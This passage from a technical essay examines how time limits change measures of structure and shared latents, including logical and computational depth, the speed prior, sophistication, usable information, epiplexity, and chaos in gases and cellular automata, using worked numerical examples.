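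1. Let q(y) be the sum of p over all the strings that F turns into y. One can produce y with this probability by quickly printing one of those strings and running F, so q also corresponds to a time limit, though a larger one.
2. Divide m(y) among the strings that F turns into y, in proportion to p. The share of x is m(y) × p(x)/q(y).
3. The shares for each y add up to m(y), so all the shares together add up to at most 1. A program can also approximate each share from below. Any probabilities with these two properties are at most a constant multiple of m, so m(y) × p(x)/q(y) ≤ c × m(x).
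4. Rearranging gives m(y)/q(y) ≤ c × m(x)/p(x).

So if a time limit adds 1,000 bits to the description of y, it must add nearly 1,000 bits to the description of x. Bienvenu and Porter use the inequality to prove the law for infinite sequences. They also show that a program supplied with endless coin flips has zero probability of computing a sequence that is deep under every computable time limit.

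Deep structure therefore comes either from a long computation or from something that was already deep. Bennett compares two flasks of nutrient solution. Bacteria will almost certainly not appear in a sterile flask within a day, although thermodynamics allows it. If the flask starts with one bacterium, its descendants fill the solution overnight. The single bacterium was already nearly as deep as the whole culture, and copying it adds very little depth.

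Two shallow objects can also be deep when taken together. Let x be a deep string with a short rule, let r be a string of coin flips of the same length, and make y by flipping the bits of r wherever x has a one. Both r and y look like noise, and each is shallow alone, but the pair is deep because a fast program can recover x from it. An agent with unlimited computing time can treat r and y as nearly the same string, since the short rule for x converts either into the other. An agent without time to run the rule would have to store much more than the rule to see any connection between them.

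### Computational depth

Logical depth is a number of steps. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, measure a similar quantity in bits. The computational depth of x at time limit t is

K^t(x) − K(x),

the number of bits by which the limit lengthens the shortest description. The definitions are closely linked: depth_s(x) exceeds t exactly when no program less than s bits above the minimum finishes within t steps, or in other words when K^t(x) − K(x) ≥ s.

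Antunes and colleagues prove that many strings have large computational depth. At least 2^100 of the 1,000-bit strings have a depth of about 900 bits, apart from a logarithmic term, even with a limit of 2^1,000 steps. Such strings are still rare, and at most about one string in 2^d can have a depth of d bits, because most strings have no program much shorter than a plain copy.

When computational depth is small, bounded and unbounded agents can use nearly the same descriptions. If the depth is 10 bits, an unbounded agent can adopt the bounded agent's program, which is only 10 bits longer than the shortest one. The two agents may still use different programs, however, and a bounded agent may be unable to translate between two equally good ones, as with the seeds s and w = h(s).

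The short program for a shallow object can still be hard to find. The output of a pseudorandom generator is shallow, because the generator and its seed form a short, fast program. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object *cryptic* if it is hard to get from the object to one of its nearly shortest programs. Conditional depth, K^t(y|x) − K(y|x), measures this difficulty. Given a pseudorandom string, an agent with unlimited computation needs almost no further bits to find its 128-bit seed. If the best fast method is to include the seed in the program, the seed is about 128 bits deep relative to the string.

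Conditional depth also measures how much a time limit weakens the agreement theorem for programs. The theorem guarantees that K(Λ′|Λ) is small, but a short program can translate Λ into Λ′ within time t only if K^t(Λ′|Λ) is small. The difference, K^t(Λ′|Λ) − K(Λ′|Λ), is by definition the depth of Λ′ relative to Λ.

A solution that is not too deep relative to its puzzle is easy to find. In *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find*, Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006) consider a logical formula with a satisfying assignment of depth d relative to the formula. Suppose the shortest description of the assignment takes m bits without a time limit and m + d bits with one. Roughly 2^m satisfying assignments must then have fast descriptions of at most m + d bits, because otherwise the assignment's position in a list of them would describe it in fewer than m bits. A random program of m + d bits therefore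 prints one of them with a probability of about 2^−d. Apart from polynomial factors, the search takes about a million attempts for d = 20, but it is infeasible for d = 128.

The same paper proves a slow growth law for computational depth. Under a standard assumption about replacing random bits with pseudorandom ones, a polynomial-time function can raise the depth of an n-bit string by at most O(log n). The law needs some assumption because, if fast randomised programs could do everything that takes exponential time, which Antunes and colleagues consider unlikely, one of them could turn coin flips into a string with a depth of nearly n bits. Doty and Moser, in *Feasible Depth*, define versions of depth for polynomial-time and finite-state machines that also have slow growth laws.

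### A 300-bit rule and a 20,000-bit table

Suppose that on some fixed machine, a 300-bit rule prints a million-bit data set x in 2^60 steps, and no shorter program prints x. A second program, 20,000 bits long, prints x in 2^30 steps because nearly all of it is a table of the rule's intermediate results. Suppose also that no program shorter than the second prints x in under 2^60 steps. At a billion steps per second, the rule takes about 37 years and the second program takes about one second.

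Then x has a logical depth of 2^60 at every significance level up to 19,700 bits. Its computational depth at a limit of 2^40 steps is also 19,700 bits.

The rule has the lower plain Kolmogorov complexity, at 300 bits to the table's 20,000. Levin complexity adds the logarithm of running time, which is 60 bits for the rule and 30 for the table, so the rule still scores lower, at 360 bits to 20,030. The table is a billion times faster, but this improves its score relative to the rule's by only 30 bits. An agent that minimised Levin complexity would therefore choose the rule and wait 37 years to save about 2.5 kilobytes of storage.

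A hard cap of 2^40 steps, or about 18 minutes, excludes the rule and leaves the table.

A memory cap can favour either the rule or the table. If each needs 5,000 bits of working memory in addition to its own text, only the rule fits within a cap of 10,000 bits. But if the rule instead needs a million bits of working memory, only the table fits within a cap of 100,000 bits.

So far each program has run only once, so an agent could just keep the output. Suppose instead that the agent uses the rule or table to answer new questions about the same system, and that each question needs a fresh run of the same length. If 2^50 steps count as one bit of storage, each use of the rule adds 1,024 bits to its total, and each use of the table adds about a millionth of a bit. The rule has the lower total for up to 19 uses, and the table has the lower total from the 20th. In *Derivation Depth as an Information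 Metric*, Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026) derive a similar break-even condition for databases, in which the decision to store an answer depends on how often people ask for it.

If each use instead adds the logarithm of its running time to the score, the table's score falls below the rule's only at the 657th use. If we add a single logarithm of the total running time, the table's score never falls below the rule's, because more uses raise both scores by the same amount.

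| How time or memory counts | Rule, bits | Table, bits | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (K) | 300 | 20,000 | rule |
| Levin complexity, one use | 360 | 20,030 | rule |
| Cap of 2^40 steps | excluded | 20,000 | table |
| Cap of 10,000 bits of memory, 5,000 needed for working | 300 | excluded | rule |
| One bit per 2^50 steps, 100 uses | 102,700 | 20,000 | table |
| Logarithm of time at each of 1,000 uses | 60,300 | 50,000 | table |
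| Logarithm of total time over 1,000 uses | 370 | 20,040 | rule |

The preferred latent thus changes with the price of time, though the data and the two programs stay the same.

None of these figures includes the computation needed to build the table. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes building a table from using it, with the example of chess endgame tables, which are slow to build and quick to consult. If building the 20,000-bit table takes one full run of the rule, an agent that can use 2^40 steps per task would need the steps for about a million tasks to build it, or would have to get it from someone else. The slow growth law implies that this work can't be avoided. The table can be turned into x within 2^30 steps, so it must be about as deep as x.

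To an unlimited agent, the rule and the table are the same latent in different forms. The rule determines the table, and since each has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 300 bits, symmetry of information implies that a short program can also compute the rule from the table. Neither conversion is practical for an agent with 18 minutes. Running the rule to get the table takes decades, and recovering the rule from the table may require searching through 2^300 programs.

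### The speed prior

A prior gives each possible string a probability before any data arrive. One standard prior weights each program p by 2^−|p|, where |p| is the program's length, regardless of running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior also accounts for running time. *The New AI* derives this prior from the postulate that the strings no method can compute within time t have a combined probability at most inversely proportional to t.

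A simple way to satisfy this postulate is to divide each program's weight by its running time. The weight is then 2^−(|p| + log t), which uses the same sum as Levin complexity. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* connects the prior to Levin complexity through an algorithm called FAST, which prints x after about 2^Kt(x) steps.

Despite its name, the speed prior strongly favours the slow rule in the example, giving it a weight of 2^−360 against 2^−20,030 for the table. The table would outweigh the rule only if the prior divided by at least the 657th power of the running time. The prior assumes that whatever produced the data probably did not compute for very long. It does not set a deadline for the predicting agent.

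Using the speed prior itself takes a lot of computation. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) propose a variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* and prove that it can predict sequences from any distribution whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can estimate. Their algorithm for computing this variant takes doubly exponential time, and they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. They also prove that Schmidhuber's original version predicts well when a program can compute the sequence deterministically in polynomial time, but they leave open whether it does so for random sequences.

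### Whether a stored result is a natural abstraction

Once an agent has the rule, the table adds almost nothing to K. This counts against calling the table a natural abstraction, because the same is true of far too many other strings. For example, the rule also determines the contents of its working memory at step 2^59, and those contents written backwards. Nearly all such strings are useless to everyone, and K does not distinguish the table from them.

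The choice of table also depends on the agent. If tables of different sizes are available, an agent with more time may keep a shorter one, and an agent that expects few questions may keep none. But a natural abstraction is supposed to reflect the environment, not the resources of the agent studying it.

But K also leaves out differences that matter to every agent with limited time. One of Bennett's examples concerns the halting problem, which is to decide which programs eventually stop. One could store the answers in a table with an entry for each program. The digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a random program halts, hold the same answers in exponentially fewer bits. However, omega is shallow and random, and getting the answers out of it takes so long that it can't replace the table in practice.

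In a 2012 post, Bennett calls a deep object *wise* if having it makes many other interesting deep objects shallow. The halting table is wise in this sense. An object is merely *ambitious* if it sets off a long computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out. The 300-bit rule is an example. A wise object is useful for many separate tasks, so agents with different goals have a reason to keep it. Sunehag's examples include Hashlife, an algorithm for the Game of Life that stores blocks of cells with their later states and looks them up whenever a block recurs. The stored blocks add almost nothing to K beyond the rules and the starting pattern, but they save computation.

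A better test applies mediation and redundancy with K^t in place of K. Suppose ten data sets each depend on the table and on 1,000 bits of their own details. With a cap of 2^40 steps for each data set, describing them separately takes 210,000 bits, while describing them together with one copy of the table takes 30,000. The table is therefore part of what they share, whereas including the working memory at step 2^59 need not save any bits. If agents can also quickly read the table from each data set, and can sample data from their own latents, they can use those samples to translate between their versions of the table.

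By this test, the table is natural only relative to a time limit. With a limit of 2^60 steps per data set, the ten descriptions take 10,300 bits in total, and the shared latent is the rule. But the table is the best choice for every limit from 2^30 steps to just under 2^60, so two agents can differ in speed by a factor of almost a billion and both prefer it. If a table were best only over a twofold range of limits, the case for calling it natural would be much weaker, because few agents would have a limit in that range.

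## Separating structure from noise for a bounded observer

Time-bounded complexity measures how long a fast description has to be, but not how much of it is structure. A table of 20,000 bits and a record of 20,000 coin flips each add 20,000 bits, though only the table helps to describe the next data set. A latent that agents can share should be in the structural part of their descriptions, so we need a way to separate that part from the noise.

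### Sufficient statistics and sophistication

An observer with unlimited computing power can describe a string x by naming a finite set S that contains it, then giving x's position in a list of the set's members. This takes K(S) + log|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. If the total is close to K(x), the set is a *sufficient statistic* for x, meaning that the set captures the regularities in x and the position is noise.

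Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic information theory*, use strings with a given number of ones as an example. For a typical 1,000-bit string x with 100 ones, S can be the set of all 1,000-bit strings with 100 ones. Once the length is known, describing S takes about 10 bits, and specifying the position of x in S takes about 464 more. The set that contains only x is also a sufficient statistic, but it counts all 474 bits as structure. The *minimal* sufficient statistic is the one with the shortest description, which here is S.

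Moshe Koppel introduced a similar measure in 1988, using programs in place of sets. The sophistication of x is the length of the structural part of a shortest two-part description:

soph_c(x) = min { |p| : p halts on every input, and p(d) = x for some d with |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }.

Here p is the structure, d is the noise, and c is the number of bits by which the description may exceed the shortest one. In *Sophistication as randomness deficiency*, Mota, Aaronson and colleagues (2013) define a version based on sets, as the number of bits needed to specify a set in which x is a typical member. They credit Nikolay Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi with showing that the two versions agree up to small terms.

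The program p has to halt on every input because otherwise it could be an interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives. The shortest program for x would then go into d, and every string would be all noise. The halting requirement excludes interpreters because some of the programs they might receive run forever. *Meaningful Information* identifies this requirement as the key to a nontrivial split.

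### Why sophistication is no use to real agents

It is hard to give an example of a highly sophisticated string, and sampling from a simple distribution will almost never produce one. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, show that a sample from any distribution is typical of it to within c bits with probability at least 1 − 2^−c, so the structure in the sample is almost never more complex than the distribution. They regard it as a philosophical question whether strings without a simple model occur in the real world.

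No one can prove that a particular string is highly sophisticated, either. Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal system has a limit L such that it cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, where K(x) is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. If it could do so for a very large L, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first such proof and print its x. That program would be far shorter than L, so K(x) would be less than L, which contradicts the proof. A highly sophisticated string also has high Kolmogorov complexity, so the same limit applies. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas frontier AI models encode terabytes.

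Antunes and Fortnow (2003), in *Sophistication Revisited*, proved that strings of maximum sophistication nevertheless exist. A counting argument gives an example and shows what its structure consists of:

1. Consider every set of 1,000-bit strings that has at most 2^598 members and a program of at most 400 bits. There are fewer than 2^401 such sets, so together they contain fewer than 2^999 strings, which is less than half of all 1,000-bit strings. Let x be the first string in none of them.
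2. Any set that contains x and has a program of at most 400 bits must have more than 2^598 members. Giving the position of x in it takes over 598 bits.
3. K(x) is only a little more than 400. If someone knows how many programs of up to 400 bits eventually halt, they can run all of these programs until that many have halted. The others never will. They can then list the sets and find x.

A sufficient statistic for x therefore needs more than 400 bits, so nearly the whole description is structure. This structure is a count of halting programs. The count is enough to work out which programs of up to 400 bits halt, but no computable function of the maximum program length bounds the time this takes.

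Sophistication has this problem in general. Suppose one of the nearly shortest programs for x halts within t steps, and t is easy to describe. An interpreter that stops after t steps halts on every input, so it qualifies as p, and the program for x is treated as noise and put in d. A string can therefore be highly sophisticated only if all its nearly shortest programs run for longer than any time limit with a short description. This agrees with Antunes and Fortnow's result that strings of maximum sophistication are the deepest strings.

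By this argument, the data set with a 300-bit rule that takes 2^60 steps has almost no sophistication, since 2^60 is easy to describe. Its minimal structure is little more than an interpreter with a time limit. Sophistication therefore leaves out the kind of structure that agents with limited time could use. *m-sophistication* (2010) shows that minimal sufficient statistics also contain a substantial amount of information unrelated to halting, but this doesn't make them faster to use. The paper also notes that sophistication is unstable when c changes.

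### Usable information

Another approach is to limit the predictor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones. A predictor f receives Z and assigns probabilities to the values of Y. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the expected code length under the best allowed predictor:

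H_V(Y|Z) = min { E[log(1/f(Y|Z))] : f in V }.

The V-information from Z to Y is the number of bits that Z saves:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z),

where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty for predictors that ignore Z. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

V-information is asymmetric because Z may be easy to predict from Y when Y is hard to predict from Z. For example, let Z be two fair coin flips, a and b, and let Y record whether they match. Suppose a predictor can read only one bit of its input but can then assign any probabilities. Reading one bit of Z doesn't help predict Y, so I_V(Z→Y) = 0. Reading Y narrows Z from four possibilities to two, so I_V(Y→Z) = 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both directions.

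Processing Z can also increase the V-information about Y, though it can never increase the Shannon information. If someone compares a with b and records the result in a single bit, a predictor can read Y from that bit, so the usable information about Y rises from 0 bits to 1. Decrypting a message likewise increases the usable information for a reader who cannot decrypt it themselves.

V-information measures what remains unpredictable but not how much structure the prediction needs, because it does not count the length of the predictor. Finzi and colleagues also object that it limits the time for making a prediction but not the time for finding the predictor.

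### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues show that sophistication can't be fixed by replacing K(x) with K^t(x) in its definition. An interpreter with a timer then works for every string, so every string has constant sophistication.

Their own measure, published in January 2026, uses probability distributions as models. A program P is an allowed model only if it can both draw a sample and compute the probability of any string within T(n) steps, where n is the length of the data. This excludes an interpreter fed with random programs, because sampling from it is fast but computing a string's probability is generally slow, as it is for a generator with an unknown seed.

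For a random variable X over n-bit strings, the best allowed model is

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log(1/P(X))] },

where the minimum is over all programs that meet the time limit. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest. The epiplexity of X is the length of this model, and the time-bounded entropy is the expected number of bits that it still needs to encode the data:

S_T(X) = |P*|,  H_T(X) = E[log(1/P*(X))].

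The sum of the two is at least the ordinary entropy H(X). It is at most n plus a constant, because the observer can always model the data as fair coin flips. More time cannot increase the sum, but it can increase or decrease either part.

The 10,000-bit output of a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed shows how the split depends on what counts as random.

| Data, for a polynomial-time observer | Epiplexity, bits | Time-bounded entropy, bits |
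|---|---|---|
| 10,000 fair coin flips | a few | 10,000 |
| 0101… or 1010…, each with probability one half | a few | about 1 |
| Generator output, with a new random seed each time | a few | nearly 10,000 |
| Generator output, with one fixed seed | about 2,100 | close to 0 |

With a new seed each time, a model that has one seed built in fails on nearly every sample. Finzi and colleagues prove that if no fast test can distinguish the output from random bits with an advantage above ε, then the time-bounded entropy is at least n − 2 − nε, and the epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. The proof turns any good model into a test:

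1. Take any fast model P. For each t from 1 to n, test whether P gives a string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). The probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings pass. A random string therefore passes with a probability of at most 2^−t.
2. The test is fast because P can compute probabilities quickly. The generator's output therefore passes with a probability of at most 2^−t + ε.
3. P can save t bits or more on a string only if the string passes test t. Adding up over all t, the expected saving is at most 1 + nε bits.
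4. P therefore needs nearly n bits for the data. Since the best total is at most n plus a constant, almost nothing is left for the model.

With n = 10,000 and an advantage of one in a million, the time-bounded entropy is at least 9,997 bits.

With one fixed seed, the best model is the generator with that seed built in. The seed then counts as structure, so epiplexity depends on which parts of the process we treat as fixed.

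A calculation from the definition shows that the split between structure and noise can be ambiguous even without cryptography. For 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads one time in ten, a model that states this frequency uses about 10 bits for the frequency and 469 for the data. A model that treats every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely uses no bits for the frequency and about 474 for the data. The totals are so close that details of the programming language determine which model is best, and therefore whether the frequency counts as structure or noise. Information that a model could contain is sure to count as structure only if no fast model can average over the alternatives. Averaging over a generator's possible seeds would take too long.

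### How much structure provably exists

Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, some random variables over n-bit strings have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which is quick to compute with a secret key but which no fast test can distinguish from a random function by querying it.

Suppose the function has an m-bit key, and each sample is a random m-bit input followed by the function's output, about 4m bits long. A model with the key built in uses m bits plus a constant for the model and m bits for the data, to encode the input. A model without the key needs about 5m bits for the data. If a short model did well for many different keys, it would give a fast test for distinguishing the function's outputs from random bits, which a pseudorandom function rules out. Each short model can therefore do well for only a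 negligible share of keys. There are about 2^(s+1) models of up to s bits. If s is log m, the keys for which any of these models does well are still only a small share, so there is some key for which none of them does well.

This lower bound is weak. For m = 1,000 it is about 10 bits, ignoring constants, while the model with the key has more than 1,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues say that logarithmic growth is far from the power laws they see in some natural data. The bound is weak because of the assumption, since a negligible share is smaller than one over any polynomial, which is only enough to rule out polynomially many models. If every fast test had an advantage of at most 2^−√m, the same proof would give an epiplexity of about √m.

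The proof also does not identify a key that works, so it gives no specific example. Sophistication has the same problem, though Chaitin's theorem is not the cause in the case of epiplexity.

An observer who sees only the samples could not find the key. *The program is still there* (2026) proves that if one-way functions exist, there are strings of N bits that all have fast programs of about √N bits, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For N = 10,000, these lengths are 100 bits and 5,000 bits. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could build the shortest program one bit at a time.

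*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly criticizes epiplexity as a "static, in-principle quantity" that does not depend on how learning happens. Finzi and colleagues say that their single time limit covers both training and inference. This is true of their estimates, where the program that counts as the model also trains a neural network. But the definition also allows a program with the key already built in, however long the key would have taken to find.

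### Predicting in two orders

For ordinary entropy, H(X) + H(Y|X) equals H(Y) + H(X|Y). Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails for time-bounded entropy if one-way permutations exist. Let X be n random bits and let Y = f(X) for a one-way permutation f. Then, with a polynomial time limit,

H_T(Y) + H_T(X|Y) > H_T(X) + H_T(Y|X) + c log n

for every constant c, once n is large enough. The conditional quantities use models that receive the other variable as input.

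As with K^t, the gap comes from predicting X from Y. If the best model of X given Y typically encoded X in only 3 log n bits, a sample from it would invert f with probability about 1/n³, which is too high for a one-way function.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X) fails for V-information in general, but suggest that it might hold if V is the set of polynomial-time functions. The same argument about inverting f applies to that set, so the rule fails there too if one-way permutations exist.

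Finzi and colleagues add a corollary about polynomial-time models that can predict X and f(X) in either order. If such a model predicts X and then f(X) almost perfectly, its probabilities for the reverse order must violate Bayes' theorem for at least one X, by a factor that grows faster than any polynomial. A fast agent can therefore make good forward predictions that are inconsistent with its backward ones.

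One of Finzi and colleagues' methods for estimating epiplexity subtracts description lengths, relying on symmetry of information. They acknowledge that this is not rigorous under a time limit. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) develop a method that encodes the model explicitly instead.

### Emergence as a difference between two time limits

The theorem on one-way permutations concerns noise, but a time limit can also add structure. Finzi and colleagues define emergence by comparing observers with two time limits, T1 and T2, where T1 becomes a vanishing fraction of T2 as n grows. Let Φ be a rule that updates an n-bit state X, and let Φ^k be k updates in a row. The rule is *epiplexity-emergent* for X if, for some pair of limits and some choice of k that may depend on n,

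- S_T1(Φ(X)|X) − S_T2(Φ(X)|X) stays bounded as n grows, and
- S_T1(Φ^k(X)|X) − S_T2(Φ^k(X)|X) grows without bound.

The two observers need about the same structure to predict one step. To predict many steps, the faster observer can still run the rule, but the slower one needs a longer model. In the Game of Life, the longer model would describe the types of moving objects, and the slower observer would have reason to learn more types on larger boards. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets the definition. They expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the emergent behaviour.

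Emergence requires more than a prediction that is slow to compute. It requires shortcuts that shorten the description of the result by more than their own length. If Φ^k scrambled the state so well that the slower observer could find no shortcut, the observer would treat the result as noise, with high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Mathematics may be another example. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, an explainer of the paper, considers all theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can list them by trying every string, so they have little structure for an observer with unlimited time. An observer with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that contains the most reusable parts of mathematics.

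The requirement to compute probabilities can also add structure. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues conjecture that the best model of some data can be arbitrarily longer than the program that generated the data, even if the observer has more time than the generator used.

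This structure may disappear when the observer gets more background knowledge. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the theory to simulated market crises. A risk model that receives only the simulated prices has to learn their patterns. If it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can collapse, but only if the model has enough time to use the code.

### The same amount of structure in different latents

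Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer's best model contains, in bits, but not what that structure is. Two observers could therefore have the same epiplexity but share no latents, as three examples derived from the definition show.

Two observers with the same time limit can learn different structure from the same data, even when no cryptography is involved. Suppose that some data take 100,000 bits to encode as noise and contain two unrelated regularities. Using either one adds 1,000 bits to the model, saves 5,000 data bits, and takes 70% of the available time, so an observer can use only one. Alice uses one and Bob uses the other. Each has an epiplexity of 1,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 95,000 bits, but their models have nothing in common. With twice the time, each would use both regularities, and their models would agree.

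The second example reuses the strings s and w = h(s), where h is a one-way permutation, but w is now the fixed key of a pseudorandom function. Alice's model contains s and Bob's contains w. The models make identical predictions and, if we again don't count the code for h, are equally long, but Bob cannot efficiently compute s from w. The data has the same epiplexity whichever model we choose.

Third, a latent may not be part of the structure. In Kirchner's source of three-word texts, the topic is a natural latent, but it changes from text to text. A model of many such texts contains the rule that connects topics to words, and each text's topic takes one data bit. Alice and Bob could then share a latent that epiplexity does not include. The program version of the agreement theorem is closer to epiplexity because its latent is a fixed string that helps produce every observable.

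*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives epiplexity a second definition, the mutual information between an agent's internal state and a variable Z that represents the environment's latent structure. In a benchmark, the designers can supply Z. This definition sometimes guarantees that Alice's and Bob's latents overlap. If Z has 1,500 bits of entropy and each latent is a function of Z with 1,000 bits, the latents must share at least 500 bits, because together they cannot contain more than Z does. If Z has 2,000 bits or more, they may share nothing. Even when they must overlap, the shared bits may be infeasible to extract.

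One can instead test for a shared latent by measuring the V-information from Alice's latent to Bob's and from Bob's to Alice's. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses usable information to compare the internal representations of neural networks. With polynomial-time predictors, the V-information would be near zero in both directions for the two unrelated regularities. For the keys s and w, these predictors could recover all of w from s, but not all of s from w.

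Translation by sampling gives a lower bound on this measure. In the example with two batches of coin flips, someone who knows the bias can guess the second batch's median with an error rate of about 1.3%. A predictor that gives its guess a probability of 98.7% leaves about 0.10 bits of uncertainty, so at least 0.90 of the median's 1 bit is usable.

These measurements compare latents that two observers already have. An agreement theorem would have to show in advance that the observers' best models contain latents with high usable information about each other. The proof for unlimited agents doesn't carry over directly to time-bounded entropy, because it uses the chain rule, which time-bounded entropy need not satisfy.

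The content of the structure also matters when a model has to use it for a new task. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task, because a model may learn a great deal of structure irrelevant to that task. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses epiplexity to choose training data, and notes that the original paper did not explain how epiplexity corresponds to generalization. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) considers conditional epiplexity, S_T(V|U), which measures the structure needed to predict one part of the data from another. This is closer to describing what two observables share, but it is still a number of bits, and two observers could reach the same number with different models.

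## Chaos and temperature: missing information or missing computation

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell take distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium as the observables. Every chunk has the same temperature, so it can be determined from any one chunk. Given the temperature, the positions and velocities of the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in another.

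The usual argument extends this to a single isolated gas at two times. Chaos, the rapid growth of tiny differences between states, supposedly erases every detail of the earlier state except the energy, which is conserved and fixes the temperature. This extension depends much more on what the observer can measure and compute.

### The whole state as a shared latent

In classical mechanics, the complete state of an isolated gas at noon (X1) determines its complete state at one o'clock (X2), and X2 also determines X1. The complete state is therefore an exact natural latent. Any other natural latent must carry the same information, which rules out temperature, because temperature leaves out almost all the information that X1 contains about X2.

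Kolmogorov complexity leads to the same conclusion. Aaronson, in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, points out that a program can print the state after t steps from the initial state, the rule and the number t. From a simple start, K therefore grows no faster than log t. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, prove a general version. If f is a computable one-to-one rule, and the state x has no information in common with f, then

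0 ≤ K(f(x)) − K(x) ≤ K(f), up to a constant.

If f applies a short physical law for some length of time, K(f) is little more than the number of bits needed to state that time. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that any duration up to the age of the universe, counted in Planck times, takes at most about 219 bits to state. An entropy increase of one joule per kelvin is about 10^23 bits. They conclude that the increases physicists measure must come from coarse-graining, which means dividing the possible states into cells and recording only the cell, because exact deterministic dynamics cannot produce them.

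The version with distant chunks does better. At equilibrium, all states of a given energy are equally likely, and reversible dynamics only rearranges them. Distant chunks therefore stay nearly independent given the temperature, no matter how much computing power the observer has.

This changes if the gas started in a special state. Suppose all the atoms began in the left half of a box, which makes the entropy one bit per atom lower than if they had filled it. Reversible dynamics preserves the total entropy, so after the gas has spread out, this deficit remains as correlations between its parts. For a cubic centimetre of gas at room conditions, it is about 2.5 × 10^19 bits. An observer with the full state and unlimited computing could use these correlations to work out where the gas came from.

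### Running out of digits

The doubling map is a simple example of chaos. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6, then to 0.2, then to 0.4. In binary, each step shifts the digits one place left and drops the digit that crosses the binary point.

Suppose an instrument measures the starting value to 52 binary digits, roughly the precision of an ordinary floating-point number. After 10 steps, the observer knows 42 digits of the current value, and after 52 steps, none. If all starting values are equally likely, each binary digit is independent of the others and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The measurement consists of digits 1 to 52, and the value after 52 steps consists of digits 53 onwards, so the measurement gives no information about that value.

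A faster computer makes no difference, because predicting the map only requires reading off digits. A better instrument extends the prediction, but only by one step for each extra bit of precision. To predict 1,000 steps ahead, the observer would have to measure the starting value to about one part in 10^301.

The doubling map destroys a digit at every step, which reversible physics cannot do. Ebtekar and Hutter describe a similar but reversible map, a simplified multibaker map. Its state is a position and a row of digits that is endless in both directions. Each step shifts the row by one place and then applies a fixed one-to-one rule to the position and the next digit. For example, the position could move left if the digit is 0 and right if it is 1. The map keeps the used digits, but each step moves them to a less significant place in a second coordinate.

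If the starting digits are random, the position follows an exact random walk, although every step is deterministic and reversible. An observer who knows the next 52 digits can predict 52 steps perfectly. By step 100, the position depends on 48 unknown digits, and the prediction is typically off by about 7 places. An observer who sees only the last 52 used digits can retrace at most 52 steps.

### Nothing lost, but too much to compute

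A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update by a fixed local rule. A reversible one can obscure its past without losing any information. One such automaton computes each cell's next value from its current neighbourhood, then flips the result if the cell was on in the step before the current one. Given two successive grids, the same formula can compute the grid that preceded them.

Suppose the grid has a million cells and the observer sees all of them in both grids. These two million bits fix the entire past. To go back 10^12 steps, the observer has to update 10^18 cells, which takes about 32 years at a billion updates per second. A machine a million times faster needs 17 minutes. (This assumes that the rule has no shortcut, which is hard to prove for any particular automaton.)

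Rewinding the automaton takes no more computation than running it forwards, so a limited observer can recover its recent past but not its distant past. A block cipher can make even the previous step too hard to recover. Suppose someone encrypts a text of 10,240 bits with a 128-bit key that the observer can't see, and half the bits of the text are predictable from the rest. Decrypting with a wrong key gives what looks like random bits, and the chance that all 5,120 predictable bits would match their predicted values is about 2^−5,120. There are only 2^128 keys, so almost certainly only the correct one gives a sensible text. The encrypted text therefore determines the original, but it looks like noise to an observer with limited computation.

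| System | What the observer lacks | Effect of a faster computer | Effect of a better instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling map, measured to 52 bits | later digits | none | one more step per extra bit |
| Reversible automaton, fully visible | time to rewind | recovers more of the past | none |
| Block cipher, key hidden | the key, or time to search for it | recovers the text if it can search 2^128 keys | recovers the text at once if it reveals the key |

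In all three cases, a limited observer would do well to replace the detail with a summary. The summary for the doubling map is due to a *measurement limit*, so the observer would keep it if computers improved while instruments stayed the same. The observer could then abandon the summaries for the automaton and the cipher, which are due to a *computing limit*.

### The temperature of a real gas and of a simulated one

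In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore give figures for a cubic centimetre of argon. Specifying the positions and velocities of all its atoms (its microstate) to a fixed precision takes about 6.6 × 10^20 bits, or roughly 26 bits per atom. Over one nanosecond, chaos makes about half of this information useless for prediction.

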